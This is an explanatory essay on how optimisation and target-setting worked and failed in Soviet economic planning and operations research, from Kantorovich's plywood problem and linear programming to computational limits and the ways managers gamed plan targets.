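# How optimisation in economic planning and operations research failed in practice

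## What it means to optimise a plan

Economic planning means deciding in advance what to produce and stock, what to charge, and which machines, materials and people to use. Planners long relied on experience and rules of thumb. From the late 1930s, a few mathematicians proposed expressing the plan's goal as a number, writing down the limits the plan must respect, and computing the best plan within those limits. Operations research, the applied science of how organisations run, took up the idea after the Second World War, and governments and firms have used it ever since. They have also used a blunter tool, numerical targets with rewards or punishments attached. Both methods have a long record of failures, and people easily mistake a failure of one for a failure of the other.

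### Two machines and two kinds of wood

In 1937 engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust took a problem to Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematics professor in Leningrad in his mid-twenties. (Gardner's *L. V. Kantorovich* (1990) gives this date; Uchoa and Sadykov's *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)* (2024) gives 1938.) The trust had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood, and it needed the peeled wood in fixed proportions. Each machine was relatively better at some kinds than at others. The engineers wanted to know how to divide the machines' time among the kinds of wood.

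Gardner simplifies this to two machines and two types of wood. In a day, say, machine 1 can peel 10 units of either type, while machine 2 can peel 20 units of type 1 or 40 of type 2. Either machine can split its day in any proportion. The plant wants equal amounts of the two types, so only matched pairs count.

| How the machines spend the day | Type 1 | Type 2 | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
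| Each machine peels equal amounts of both | 18⅓ | 18⅓ | 18⅓ |
| Machine 1 on type 2, machine 2 on type 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine 1 on type 1, machine 2 on type 2 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Machine 1 on type 1, machine 2 half a day on each | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The last plan is the best one. Every unit of type 1 peeled on machine 1 costs the plant one unit of type 2, and on machine 2 it costs two units. So machine 1 should do nothing but type 1. That yields only 10 units, and machine 2 has to make up the rest, with 10 units of type 1 and 20 of type 2. (Gardner's text has those last two figures the wrong way round.)

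The number of pairs is the objective function here, the quantity the planner sets out to maximise or minimise. The constraints are the limits the plan must respect: each machine has one day, and nobody can work it for a negative amount of time. Linear programming is the technique of finding the best plan when the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the quantities the planner chooses. Write *a* for the share of machine 1's day that goes to type 1, and *b* for the same share on machine 2. The problem is then to make *z*, the number of pairs, as large as possible, subject to

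- *z* ≤ 10*a* + 20*b* (there are no more pairs than units of type 1)
- *z* ≤ 10(1 − *a*) + 40(1 − *b*) (nor more than units of type 2)
- *a* and *b* both between 0 and 1.

The solution is *a* = 1, *b* = ½, *z* = 20.

We can prove that no split gives 21 pairs without searching through the alternatives. With a price of 2 on each unit of type 1 and 1 on each unit of type 2, machine 1 can produce at most 20 in value in a day and machine 2 at most 40, whatever they peel, so no plan is worth more than 60. A matched pair is worth 3, so no plan contains more than 20 pairs. Kantorovich proves the general case by the same argument in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1960), the English translation of his 1939 monograph.

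The prices reflect how much an extra unit of each type would add to the plan. If the plant received a free unit of type 1, machine 2 could shift a little time towards type 2, and the plant would have two thirds of a pair more. A free unit of type 2 would add only one third of a pair, so type 1 is worth exactly twice as much as type 2, even though nobody has bought or sold either. Economists call each of these gains a shadow price, which is how much the objective would improve if one more unit of a scarce resource were available. Machine time has a shadow price too. An extra tenth of a day adds two thirds of a pair on machine 1 and one and a third pairs on machine 2, which would help a manager decide which machine to repair first.

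Shadow prices depend on the problem being solved. If the plant had to produce four units of type 2 for each unit of type 1, the best output would be 10 units of type 1 and 40 of type 2, and, as Gardner points out, any price ratio between 1 and 2 would then fit. Even the right prices don't produce the plan by themselves. At 2 to 1, machine 2's output is worth 40 whichever type it peels, so somebody still has to tell its operator to split the day between the two types.

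Common sense is enough to plan for two machines, but with eight machines and five types of wood, Kantorovich estimated that the textbook method of comparing every candidate solution would take about a billion trials. Instead, he started with guessed prices, raised the price of whichever wood was falling behind, and repeated the process. By Gardner's count, he reached the answer in seven rounds.

### How the methods spread

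Kantorovich wanted to plan the whole Soviet economy this way, but Gosplan, the state planning agency, turned him down in 1943. His work remained almost unknown in the West until 1956, according to INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research. By then George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, had found linear programming independently.

In Dantzig's account of 1947, his first model had no objective function. *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1981) explains that planners did not state goals explicitly because they could do nothing with them. Assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, for example, can be done in more than 10^100 ways, too many to compare. Those in charge issued ground rules instead, and after a while people took the rules for the goal. Dantzig wrote that a Navy man asked how to win the war would say to build battleships,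 while an Air Force general would say bombers. He replaced the ground rules with an explicit objective, though the National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Dantzig, cautions against crediting him with the concept itself. He then invented the simplex method, which searches for the best plan by moving from one corner of the set of possible plans to a neighbouring one. Dantzig recalls in *Linear Programming* that commercial use began in 1952 with the blending of petrol.

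Operations research has a different origin. The British coined the term for the work of fitting radar into Royal Air Force tactics, and it soon covered scientific advice on military operations generally. Much of that wartime work was data gathering and basic statistics, according to INFORMS's *The Origins of OR*. The sophisticated mathematics came after the war, when the field became a civilian profession. *Operational Research in War and Peace* (Kirby, 2003) traces its spread through British industry and services after 1945 and into the universities by the 1960s.

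During the Second World War, Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that hunted submarines, was short of aircraft. In work supervised by the biologist Cecil Gordon, its research section studied how flying hours, repairs and manpower depended on one another, then drew up a flying plan for a single squadron, No. 502. The squadron flew patrols whenever the weather allowed, and the section raised the number of sorties step by step until one aircraft was always waiting for a mechanic. An observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour. *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (Air Ministry, 1963) reports that in three of the five trial months the squadron beat its own previous maximum flying effort per aircraft by 61 per cent, with little change to the maintenance organisation beyond keeping it busy.

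The 61 per cent gain comes from an official history's account of one squadron, measured against past records with no comparison squadron. Men observed every half-hour may also have tried harder. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gain, and there is a plausible reason for it: maintenance labour was the real limit on flying, and the old way of running the squadron had left some of it idle. Nobody solved a linear programme to get this result, and gains of that size are not typical of optimisation. Kantorovich's critics put the usual improvement at 4 or 5 per cent. He did not dispute the figure, but replied that the improvement cost almost nothing to obtain and that across a national economy even a tenth of a per cent meant tremendous sums.

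### Computed plans and enforced targets

An optimised plan is the result of a calculation, whereas an enforced target is a number that somebody has to reach because their pay, promotion or personal safety depends on it. The target may be calculated, negotiated or simply chosen by a minister.

In the two-machine example, suppose the plant's managers drop the computed plan and reward each operator for total units peeled. The operator of machine 2 will peel 40 units of type 2 and none of type 1, while the operator of machine 1 has no reason to prefer either type of wood. Total output rises from 40 units to 50, but the number of matched pairs falls from 20 to at most 10. This happens without anyone lying or breaking a rule, and the linear programme is not at fault because nobody is following it.

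Kantorovich saw this danger. He insisted that an enterprise had to fulfil its plan for every kind of output, not just in total value or tonnage. But he also described the basic task of a Soviet enterprise as the "fulfillment and overfulfillment of its plan", which treats the plan as a target. Gardner notes that when the economists Oskar Lange and Friedrich Hayek debated in those years whether socialism could work, both sides took it as clear that Stalinist planning methods were not optimal. Stories of Soviet factories making useless goods to meet their quotas are therefore mainly evidence about enforced targets. They are relevant to optimisation only where somebody computes a good plan and then imposes it as a set of quotas, as does happen.

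Three more terms come up constantly in the history of both.

Slack is stock, capacity, time or money held beyond what the planner expects to need. It looks wasteful and sometimes is. In the 502 Squadron trial, an aircraft was always waiting for the mechanics, and this slack kept them fully employed. RAF Transport Command had the opposite problem, because sickness and leave kept its maintenance gangs from ever being at full strength. According to the Air Ministry, the researchers there recommended a reserve of men on low-priority jobs who could fill the gaps.

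A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. The share of a squadron's aircraft fit to fly is a natural proxy for how well the squadron is run, but a squadron can raise that share by flying less. Coastal Command's researchers concluded that maximum effort needed the "right, not necessarily high" share of aircraft fit to fly. Flying hours were also a proxy, for damage to the U-boat fleet.

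Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. For example, well-run air squadrons may have more aircraft fit to fly, as long as nobody is judged on that number. If an air force promotes commanders for a high figure, some will keep aircraft on the ground to raise the number, and the figure no longer shows which squadrons are well run. Later writers have split the law into several variants.

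### Where a plan can fail

A plan can go wrong because of its objective, data, model or reserves, or because of how the people it covers respond. Kantorovich anticipated some of these problems in 1939, when he set out and answered five general objections to his method, though some of his answers have held up better than others.

The objective may be wrong, or people may not agree on one. In Dantzig's battleships example, the means replaced the end. In the 1983 published version of the same reminiscences, Dantzig also attributed the ad hoc character of real planning to the many special-interest groups involved, and a faster algorithm does not resolve their disagreements.

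The data for a plan may be missing or doubtful. Kantorovich argued that doubtful data, such as expected crop yields, can still lead to good choices on average. He pointed out that the larger of two eggs may turn out to be rotten, but someone who picks the 500 largest out of 1,000 is unlikely to have chosen badly overall. This is reasonable for someone making hundreds of small choices whose errors are unrelated, but it offers little reassurance to a planner who must commit to one large plan.

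The model may leave something out. When Dantzig first presented linear programming to a large meeting, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected, "But we all know the world is nonlinear." John von Neumann answered for the nervous Dantzig that people should use the method if, and only if, their application satisfied its axioms. Dantzig later conceded that the world is nonlinear, but added that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations that planners meet in practice. Kantorovich advised finding the optimum and then correcting it for any detail left out, which works if the detail is small.

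An optimised plan keeps no reserves unless the planner requires them. The best plan for the two machines uses every minute of both, because spare time adds nothing to the objective. If machine 1 breaks down and nobody revises the plan, the day's output drops from 20 pairs to 10. A quick revision would raise that only to 13⅓. Engineers and planners call a plan brittle when it performs well under expected conditions but fails sharply outside them.

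None of Kantorovich's five objections concerns whether workers and managers might change their behaviour, or their reports, because of the plan, though one of his answers comes close to it. To critics who doubted that factories would have the figures he needed, he replied that any normal enterprise already kept output norms for each machine, since it used them to set wages. He meant this as reassurance. But because enterprises used the same figures to set pay, the people most likely to know a machine's true capacity had a reason not to reveal it. Half a century later, Gardner remarked that Kantorovich's school had never been able to account for the information problems of Soviet planning.

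## Why the Soviet economy was never planned optimally

Gosplan looked for a consistent plan for the Soviet economy, never the best one. For example, the amount of steel that factories expected to receive had to match the amount that steelworks were supposed to make. Finding such a plan is a much easier problem than Kantorovich's, but Gosplan's staff still could not solve it in any detail.

### Plans that only had to add up

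Soviet planners used a method called material balances. Each year they set an output target for every major good and estimated the available supplies. They drew up a balance sheet of each good's sources and uses, and adjusted the figures until the two sides roughly agreed. Each factory then received a plan stating how much of each input it would get and how much it had to produce. The planners did this by hand into the 1960s, according to *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a data scientist's essay based on Francis Spufford's historical novel *Red Plenty* and a 1973 study by the economist Michael Ellman.

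The trouble started when somebody changed a target. Suppose the planners want another 1,000 tractors. Say a tractor takes 3 tons of steel, a ton of steel takes 0.8 tons of coal, and the mines use up 0.05 tons of steel for every ton of coal (all invented figures). The steelworks have to make 3,000 tons more. That takes 2,400 tons of coal, which takes 120 tons of steel, which takes another 96 tons of coal, and so on in shrinking steps. The totals settle at 3,125 tons of steel and 2,500 tons of coal. If *d* is the change in the target and *A* is the table of inputs per unit of output, the full correction is

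*d* + *Ad* + *A*²*d* + *A*³*d* + …

Soviet administrators typically stopped at *Ad*. They corrected the targets of direct suppliers but not those of the suppliers' suppliers, because each further step required another round of hand calculation. In the example, they would order 3,000 tons of steel and no coal. The steelworks would then either miss the new target or burn coal already allocated to other users. The essay attributes critical shortages and idle factories to this shortcut.

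A second shortcut was to plan only the 10,000 or so most important goods, out of hundreds of thousands. Some of the goods left out were needed to make the planned ones, and a factory could wait months for a missing input.

The third was to lump goods together. Steel tubes come in thousands of types, but the planners often tracked only the tonnage of a few broad classes. If builders need 100 tons of thick tube and 100 tons of thin, and the mills deliver 160 and 40, the total still balances at 200. In practice the tonnages did balance, but there were constant surpluses of some tubes and shortages of others. Thin tube was always scarce, because the mills had to meet targets set in tons and thick tube was the easier way to make up a ton. Even without that preference, supply would not have matched need, since nobody had told the mills which tubes to make.

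Planners had a practical reason to lump products together. Manove and Weitzman (1978) point out that the centre would otherwise have had to plan at least hundreds of thousands of items, and that everyone accepts aggregation as a normal part of real planning. Better tools didn't change this much. Kushnirsky (1982), who led a modelling team at the Ukrainian branch of Gosplan's research institute from 1969, found that the most practical of the team's models used broad indicators such as national income, employment and the capital stock, which were too general to determine how thick a mill should make its tubes.

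### Kantorovich's scheme and what became of it

In 1942, Kantorovich offered Gosplan a far more ambitious proposal, a manuscript called *The Best Use of Economic Resources*. When officials met to discuss it the following year, some objected that the calculations would take an enormous amount of human labour. But the main objections were ideological, as Uchoa and Sadykov recount. Marxist doctrine held that the value of a good comes entirely from the labour needed to make it, but Kantorovich's multipliers looked like prices, and some of his models treated labour as one scarce resource among others, like machine time and electricity. One speaker remarked that "the fascist Pareto" had already proposed an optimum, which was a dangerous comparison in 1943. There was also a closed-door discussion of whether to arrest Kantorovich.

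Kantorovich kept the manuscript unpublished until 1959 and did not dare to teach linear programming at Leningrad University until 1956. Workshops still used the method. In 1948 and 1949 his colleague Viktor Zalgaller applied it at a Leningrad railway-car plant to cut metal with less waste, in one case fitting 71 different rectangular parts onto sheets. In their book about it, the two men called the shadow prices "indices", which Uchoa and Sadykov suspect was the blandest name they could think of.

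Uchoa and Sadykov find it appalling that a country at war rejected such a practical tool over doctrine. They are right about factory problems, but the officials who worried about the arithmetic had a point about the national economy. The original plywood problem had 36 variables and 12 constraints, and Kantorovich solved it by hand. No machine in 1943 could have solved even a coarse model of the Soviet economy.

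By the late 1960s political constraints had eased, and a group of economists and computer scientists known as the optimal planners were applying linear programming to whole industries. In steel, about 60,000 customers ordered 10,000 kinds of product from 500 producers, each better at making some products than others. This was the plywood problem with up to 5 million pairings of producer and product, even without accounting for transport. *Optimizing things in the USSR* reports only modest gains. It is unclear how widely the steel industry used the models or whether they improved productivity much.

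Politics explains some of this. In the cement industry, officials kept plants open that the calculations had shown to be too inefficient, or too far from their customers, to be worth running. The optimal planners also had authority over only narrow parts of the economy, so they could not extend their corrections to suppliers. And they had to use product values that administrators had set on no particular principle, so even a steelworks that followed their advice exactly would have been maximising a number that meant very little.

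### The thousand-year calculation

Even a government that wanted an optimal plan and was ready to follow it would have had to compute one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked how long that would take on a modern computer. He started from the economist Alec Nove's count of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983.

The best guarantees Shalizi had for solving a linear programme came from a family called interior-point methods. With *n* variables, *m* constraints and a tolerated error of ε, the number of arithmetic steps is at worst proportional to

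(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, *n*, the solving time grows as *n*^3.5. In 2012 a good commercial solver could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine (Shalizi generously called it one second), so Gosplan's problem looks easy at that size.

A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. Unless the plan treats coats in the two cities as different products, it ignores transport, and goods end up in the wrong place. With only 1,000 locations, the plan has 12 billion variables instead of 12 million. Solving time grows as the 3.5 power of the number of variables, so a computer that could solve the smaller problem in one second would need about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years, for the larger one. Accepting an error of one part in a thousand instead of one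 in a million would just halve the time, because solving time depends on the logarithm of the error.

Shalizi's figure multiplies one observed running time by a worst-case growth rate, so nearly everything depends on the exponent.

| If solving time grows as | 12 billion variables take |
|---|---|
| *n*^3.5 | about 1,000 years |
| *n*^2.75 | about 6 years |
| *n*² | about 12 days |
| *n* | about 17 minutes |

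The second row follows from a recent theorem. An interior-point method spends most of its time solving large systems of equations, which in theory is about as hard as multiplying large matrices. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), that matrix multiplication takes little more than *n*^2.25 steps. Using that faster multiplication in each round of the method gives *n*^2.75. Such a solver is unlikely to be practical, since algorithms of this type tend to be faster only on impossibly large problems, but the thousand-year figure was never a fundamental limit.

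Practical solvers gain more from the fact that most products don't use most other products. A tube mill needs perhaps a few hundred inputs, so nearly all the entries in the table of inputs are zero and a program can skip them. Shalizi granted that the formula covers arbitrary problems and that economic ones might be easier, but he doubted that they are, because the most useful structure would be an economy that splits into independent parts, and every part draws on the same limited supply of labour. This seems a little too pessimistic, because skipping zeros saves work even when everything is connected. How much work it would save on a whole economy is unknown.

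Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years applies roughly to the present day, because he justified starting from one second partly by allowing for another decade of improvement in computers. Faster hardware since 2012 therefore shortens the estimate less than it otherwise would. Starting from three minutes, the estimate in 2012 would have been 180,000 years.

The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. It settles the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great open questions, which was still open in February, when Natura (2026) described one possible route to a solution in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*. The proof checker Lean has verified the key claims of OpenAI's paper, according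 to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

The older algorithms were only weakly polynomial. As Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, their worst-case running time depends on the number of variables, the number of constraints and *L*, the number of bits needed to write the data down. If the same problem has longer numbers, each arithmetic operation takes more work and the guaranteed limit on the number of operations also rises. This was still true of the best interior-point bound in August 2026, which *ArcLP* (2026) gives as proportional to √*n* × *L*. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on the number of operations that depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

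The theorem changes almost nothing for economic planning. Planners know how much coal a ton of steel takes to only two or three digits, so long numbers were never the difficulty. In Shalizi's formula, the required precision already contributed least to the computing time, and *n*^3.5 contributes most. A polynomial running time can grow as *n*² or *n*^10, and proving that a strongly polynomial method exists neither lowers the exponent nor makes anyone's solver faster. Huiberts notes that working solvers use many tricks that the theory leaves out, which is also a reason not to take the thousand-year estimate too literally.

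### Fixed costs

In a linear model, a factory's ten-thousandth towel takes the same resources as its first. If later towels take more, the problem is only somewhat harder and the same interior-point methods still work. If later towels take less, as is very common because so much of production involves a fixed cost, those methods fail.

Algorithms for linear programming rely on the average of any two workable plans also being workable. Shalizi gives the example of a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, where this fails. The flight needs a crew, fuel and a runway however few people are on board, so the planner must schedule a whole flight or none. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of such yes-or-no choices. Deciding which of 100 cement works to keep open means choosing among about 10^30 combinations, and nobody has a general method guaranteed to find the best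 one in reasonable time.

AI has made some progress here as well. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm must be on a standard yes-or-no problem of this kind. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time, which is lower than the conjecture allowed but still far above any polynomial. In the same blog's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow, one of its two writers, predicts that the algorithm will never beat the solvers people already use. But he also thinks that, apart from code-breaking, hardly any real-world problems are left that would need a perfect algorithm for such choices. If so, fixed costs are a smaller obstacle than they seem in theory, at least for problems of the size people now attempt. A planner could settle for a very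 good choice of cement works. But a national plan with a fixed cost at each of the Soviet Union's 50,000 or so industrial establishments would be a much larger problem.

None of this counts in favour of markets, because the theorems showing that competitive markets are efficient also break down when unit costs fall with scale. Under those conditions, monopolies tend to replace competition.

### What the planners could not find out

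Calculating an optimal plan requires data on what every plant can do with every input. One researcher in the 1973 study complained of spending 90 per cent of the time cleaning data and 10 per cent modelling. Honest mistakes are manageable on average, as Kantorovich argued, but Soviet managers also lied about their capacity, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical way to deal with that.

More computing can help if it comes with better measurement. *Optimizing things in the USSR* suggests that tracking devices on every product and cameras checking quality might make the data problem much less serious. That is plausible for stocks and shipments, since a camera can count the tubes in a yard. But the optimisation needs to know how many tubes the mill could have made if its manager had wanted to, which is much harder to observe.

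### Choosing weights for a whole society

Before anyone can compute the best plan, someone has to decide how much to value a towel relative to a coat. Kantorovich proposed to avoid this decision by fixing the proportions of goods, as the plywood trust had done. Planners would specify a "given assortment" of goods, and the computer would calculate how to make as much of it as possible. Shalizi points out that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the assortment.

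A firm can use profit as its objective because it knows what towels and coats sell for and can work out which extra batch is worth making. A planner who sets the prices cannot use them to find out what to value. Profit is also a claim on things that other people produce, so it makes no sense for an entire economy to maximise its claims on itself.

If planners assigned the weights themselves, spending one second on each of the 12 billion product-and-place combinations, the job would take one person nearly 1,700 years at eight hours a day and 250 days a year. That is longer than Shalizi's computer would take. Seventeen hundred officials could do it in a year, but they would have to agree on the relative importance of, say, baby food in Omsk and bus tyres in Minsk. In practice most of the weights would be arbitrary.

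Voting doesn't solve this problem. If citizens voted on a summary, such as more housing and fewer tanks, and left the details to officials, the officials would still be making political decisions about who gets what, even if these looked technical. A dictator could settle the arguments but would have no real opinion about most of the 12 billion items. Even a plan everybody approved would disappoint people, because they can only guess what they will want. Shalizi concludes that any workable system needs continuous information about what people take and what they leave on the shelf. Markets provide this information, but they also involve a choice of weights, because a rich person's whim counts for more than a poor person's need.

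More computing power would help less with this obstacle than with the other three. With faster computers, planners could show the public more plans and predict their consequences better. But they still could not calculate how much one person's housing should count against another's medicine, because that question has no correct answer until people settle it among themselves.

### The socialist calculation debate

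Economists were arguing about much of this before linear programming existed. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that rational socialist planning was impossible. He argued that if the state owns all the machines and materials, nobody trades them, so they have no prices, and without prices a planner cannot tell whether a new railway is worth the steel. Kantorovich's shadow prices are a good answer in principle, because a planner can calculate them without a market. But the plywood calculation depended on known machine speeds and an agreed goal.

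Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge planning requires is local and short-lived, like the fact that a certain machine is standing idle this afternoon, and that the people who have it act on it without reporting it. Prices let them adjust to one another without anyone collecting the information in one place. Even Gosplan's own economists came close to this position. When Kantorovich's allies promoted his method again in 1954, Gosplan's economists objected that it required too much information and computing, though they were willing to see it used locally for transport and for cutting materials.

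Oskar Lange, a socialist, replied to Mises and Hayek in 1936. *Planned Economies* (2021), a set of notes by Shalizi, describes a version of his proposal in which a central board proposes prices and asks each firm what it would buy and produce at them. The board revises the prices and asks again until the answers are consistent and meet its objectives. In 1960 Dantzig and Philip Wolfe showed that a similar procedure works in theory, since a centre can reach the optimum of a suitable linear programme by repeatedly sending out prices for shared resources and receiving production offers back.

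Lange's scheme has two weaknesses, which make it a better answer to Mises than to Hayek. It does not obviously save any computation, because as far as anyone knew when Shalizi wrote, finding the optimal prices was as hard as finding the optimal plan. It also depends on firms answering truthfully, which a firm may not do if it expects its answer to affect next year's orders.

Paul Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* addresses the objection that planning a whole economy takes too much computation. A full table of inputs for the Soviet economy would have needed about 10^15 bytes of memory, so Cockshott stored only the inputs that each product uses. The program scores each industry zero if its output meets the goal, sharply negative if it falls short, and slightly positive if it exceeds it. It then moves stocks from high-scoring industries to low-scoring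 ones and repeats. On a machine capable of less than a million operations a second, it balanced a simulated economy of about 3,700 industries in just over five minutes. Running time grew roughly in line with the number of industries. A real national plan would cover twelve million products, about 3,000 times as many, but the supercomputers of the time were several thousand times faster, so Cockshott projected a similar running time.

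Shalizi answered in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that Cockshott's program solves the wrong problem. The program takes the desired output as given and allows only one way of making each product, so it never chooses what to make or how to make it. Linear programming exists to make those choices. Shalizi called it "preposterously optimistic" to think that adding up the required inputs was the hard part.

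That criticism of Cockshott's claim about optimal planning is right. But Gosplan was using material balances to try to make its plans add up, and it was failing. If factories had reported honest figures, a program like Cockshott's would have carried the tractor correction all the way back to the coal mines and kept thick tubes separate from thin ones. The experiment did not test that condition, because its data came from a random-number generator that guaranteed a workable plan. Still, modern computing probably could have fixed the arithmetic failures of Soviet planning and produced a consistent plan, though one far from optimal.

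Shalizi has never claimed that planning is impossible in principle. Planning works when the data are good, the goal is clear and the problem is small enough, and more computing power makes larger problems solvable. Large firms plan this way every day. Whether AI makes it realistic to plan a whole economy depends on two difficulties that Shalizi still names in the April 2025 update of *Planned Economies*, scale and objectives. The theorems of autumn 2026 concern only scale, and the one specifically about linear programming has little bearing even on that.

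The weights would stop mattering if an economy could produce as much of everything as people wanted. People can eat only so many beets and wear only so many coats. If all such wants were met, every shadow price would fall to zero and nobody would have to rank towels against coats. Planners would only need to ensure that enough of each good was made, which is the problem Cockshott's program addresses. Shalizi finds nothing contradictory in the idea, but thinks it would take either a great deal of volunteer labour or complete automation, "to the point of AI".

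## How Soviet enterprises gamed their plan targets

The manager of a Soviet tube mill usually knew more than anyone else about what it could produce, and had good reasons to keep that knowledge from Gosplan. Managers earned bonuses for meeting their annual and monthly targets, and missing them could end a career. Steel might arrive late, and this year's output would probably become the starting point for next year's target.

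Enterprises' plan targets kept changing. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what historians have found in the Stalin-era archives. Nearly all the plans in the ministries' files are labelled "draft" or "preliminary", and historians have found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939. An enterprise usually got a few output assignments halfway through the period they covered. In early 1933 the Politburo rejected a distribution of vehicles that its own transport committee had approved, and tripled the Kazakhstan party committee's share. In 1946 the minister of the aviation industry complained, "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times."

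People at each level protected themselves by promising less than they could deliver. Ministries often proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly imposing tougher ones on their own enterprises, and they submitted proposals at the last minute to avoid doing the work twice. In the 1950s, the American economist Joseph Berliner described similar habits among factory managers, drawing on interviews with Soviet émigrés. Émigrés are not a representative sample, but the archives support the general picture.

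### The ratchet effect

Suppose the planners pay a manager *b* roubles for every ton above target, deduct *b* for every ton below it, and set each year's target equal to the previous year's output. If the factory makes *q*₀ tons before the scheme starts and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on afterwards, the bonuses over *n* years add up to

*b*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) + *b*(*q*₂ − *q*₁) + … + *b*(*q*ₙ − *q*ₙ₋₁) = *b*(*q*ₙ − *q*₀).

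Output in the years between the first and the last cancels out of the manager's total bonus. An extra ton in year 2 earns *b* that year, but it also raises the target for year 3 by a ton, which costs *b*. This is the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because good results this year raise next year's target.

For example, take a factory that makes 100 tons and could make 110, with a bonus of 10 roubles a ton.

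| What the manager does | Output in years 1 to 5 | Total output | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to full capacity at once | 110, 110, 110, 110, 110 | 550 | 100 roubles |
| Improves a little each year | 102, 104, 106, 108, 110 | 530 | 100 roubles |
| Waits until the last year | 100, 100, 100, 100, 110 | 510 | 100 roubles |

The honest manager produces 40 tons more than the one who waits, but both earn the same. Even the final jump in output is worthwhile only for a manager who is about to leave, because a successor will have to meet the new target.

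A gentler ratchet helps less than one might expect. If the planners raise the target by only half of any overshoot, an extra ton adds half a ton to next year's target, a quarter of a ton to the one after, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of one ton. Impatience does help, because the manager gets the bonus now and loses bonuses to the higher targets only later. If the manager discounts the future at a rate *r* a year and the planners add a share λ of any overshoot to the next target, an extra ton is worth *b* × *r*/(*r* + λ), where *b* is the advertised bonus per ton. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is one eleventh of the advertised bonus under the full ratchet and one sixth under the half ratchet. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, analysed this trade-off between present rewards and future targets in a multi-period model with some randomness.

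Soviet planners improvised rather than follow a rule this simple, and their improvisation could make matters worse. Ministers sometimes ordered one factory to raise output quickly because another had fallen short, so a manager with visible spare capacity might get a higher target within weeks.

The economist Alec Nove (1958) wrote in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The extra 5 per cent secured the bonus and some credit without prompting planners to set a much harder target.

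### The 100 per cent line

Bonuses often depended on whether a factory reached its target. In his last interview, quoted by the website Nemoskva, Kantorovich complained that someone who fulfilled the plan was a hero and someone who fell one per cent short was a slacker. Under such a scheme, the ton that takes a factory from 99 to 100 per cent of its target is worth far more than any other. Factories below the target strain to reach it, while those that could go well past it have little reason to. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this crowding of results around the target a threshold effect. They name it as one of three well-documented forms of gaming in the Soviet system, along with the ratchet effect and output distortion.

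Reducing the ratchet effect can worsen the threshold effect, and vice versa. If planners give all tube mills the same target, a mill's own output doesn't raise its later targets, but the best mills can meet the target without much effort. Basing each mill's target on its own past output prevents the best mills from doing this, but gives them a reason to hide how much they can produce.

The monthly targets also produced a rhythm that Russians called *shturmovshchina*, or storming. Little got done at the start of the month, which workers nicknamed "hibernation", because materials had often not arrived. In the last third, the "fever", they worked overtime with substitute materials and improvised tools to reach the target. Then they recovered, and the cycle started again. The rush made sense for the factory, because a ton finished on 1 February was too late to save the January bonus, but customers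 got badly made goods. Managers could hardly spread the work evenly when the steel and the plan itself both came late, so better discipline inside the factory would not have fixed this.

Managers hoarded to protect themselves against late deliveries, asking for more materials than they needed and keeping spare workers and machines. They also used fixers known as *tolkachi*, or "pushers", to get supplies through personal connections. Gregory and Harrison mention a deal paid for with a suitcase full of cigarettes. Such trades broke the rules, but they were often the only way to carry out a plan that contained mistakes.

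Hoarding makes sense for a single factory but causes shortages when they all do it. Suppose ten factories need 100 tons of steel each and the steelworks make 1,000, enough for all of them. If each factory orders 120 tons, the first eight get what they asked for, the ninth gets 40 and the tenth gets nothing, so the last two learn to ask earlier and for more next time. The Soviet economy therefore had plenty of slack, but the managers who held it had good reason to deny that it existed, so planners could not send it where it was needed.

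### Tons, numbers and nails

Output distortion means raising the measured part of performance at the expense of the rest. The tube mills described in the previous section favoured thick tubes because the plan counted tons. Nove observed the same preference for weight in sheet steel. Michael Ellman's 1973 study describes a chemical-equipment factory in Tambov that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter.

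The most famous example, a Soviet nail factory, is probably not a real case. In the usual version, the factory made huge quantities of tiny nails when planners set its target by number, then a few enormous ones when they switched to weight. The giant nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, usually dated to 1954. A single nail hangs from a crane, a worker asks who needs it, and the boss answers that the important thing is that they fulfilled the plan at once. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported the two-stage story as fact and placed the factory in "Kubishev" on the Volga, presumably Kuibyshev. *Newsweek* may have had a genuine report, or it may have repeated a joke that was already circulating.

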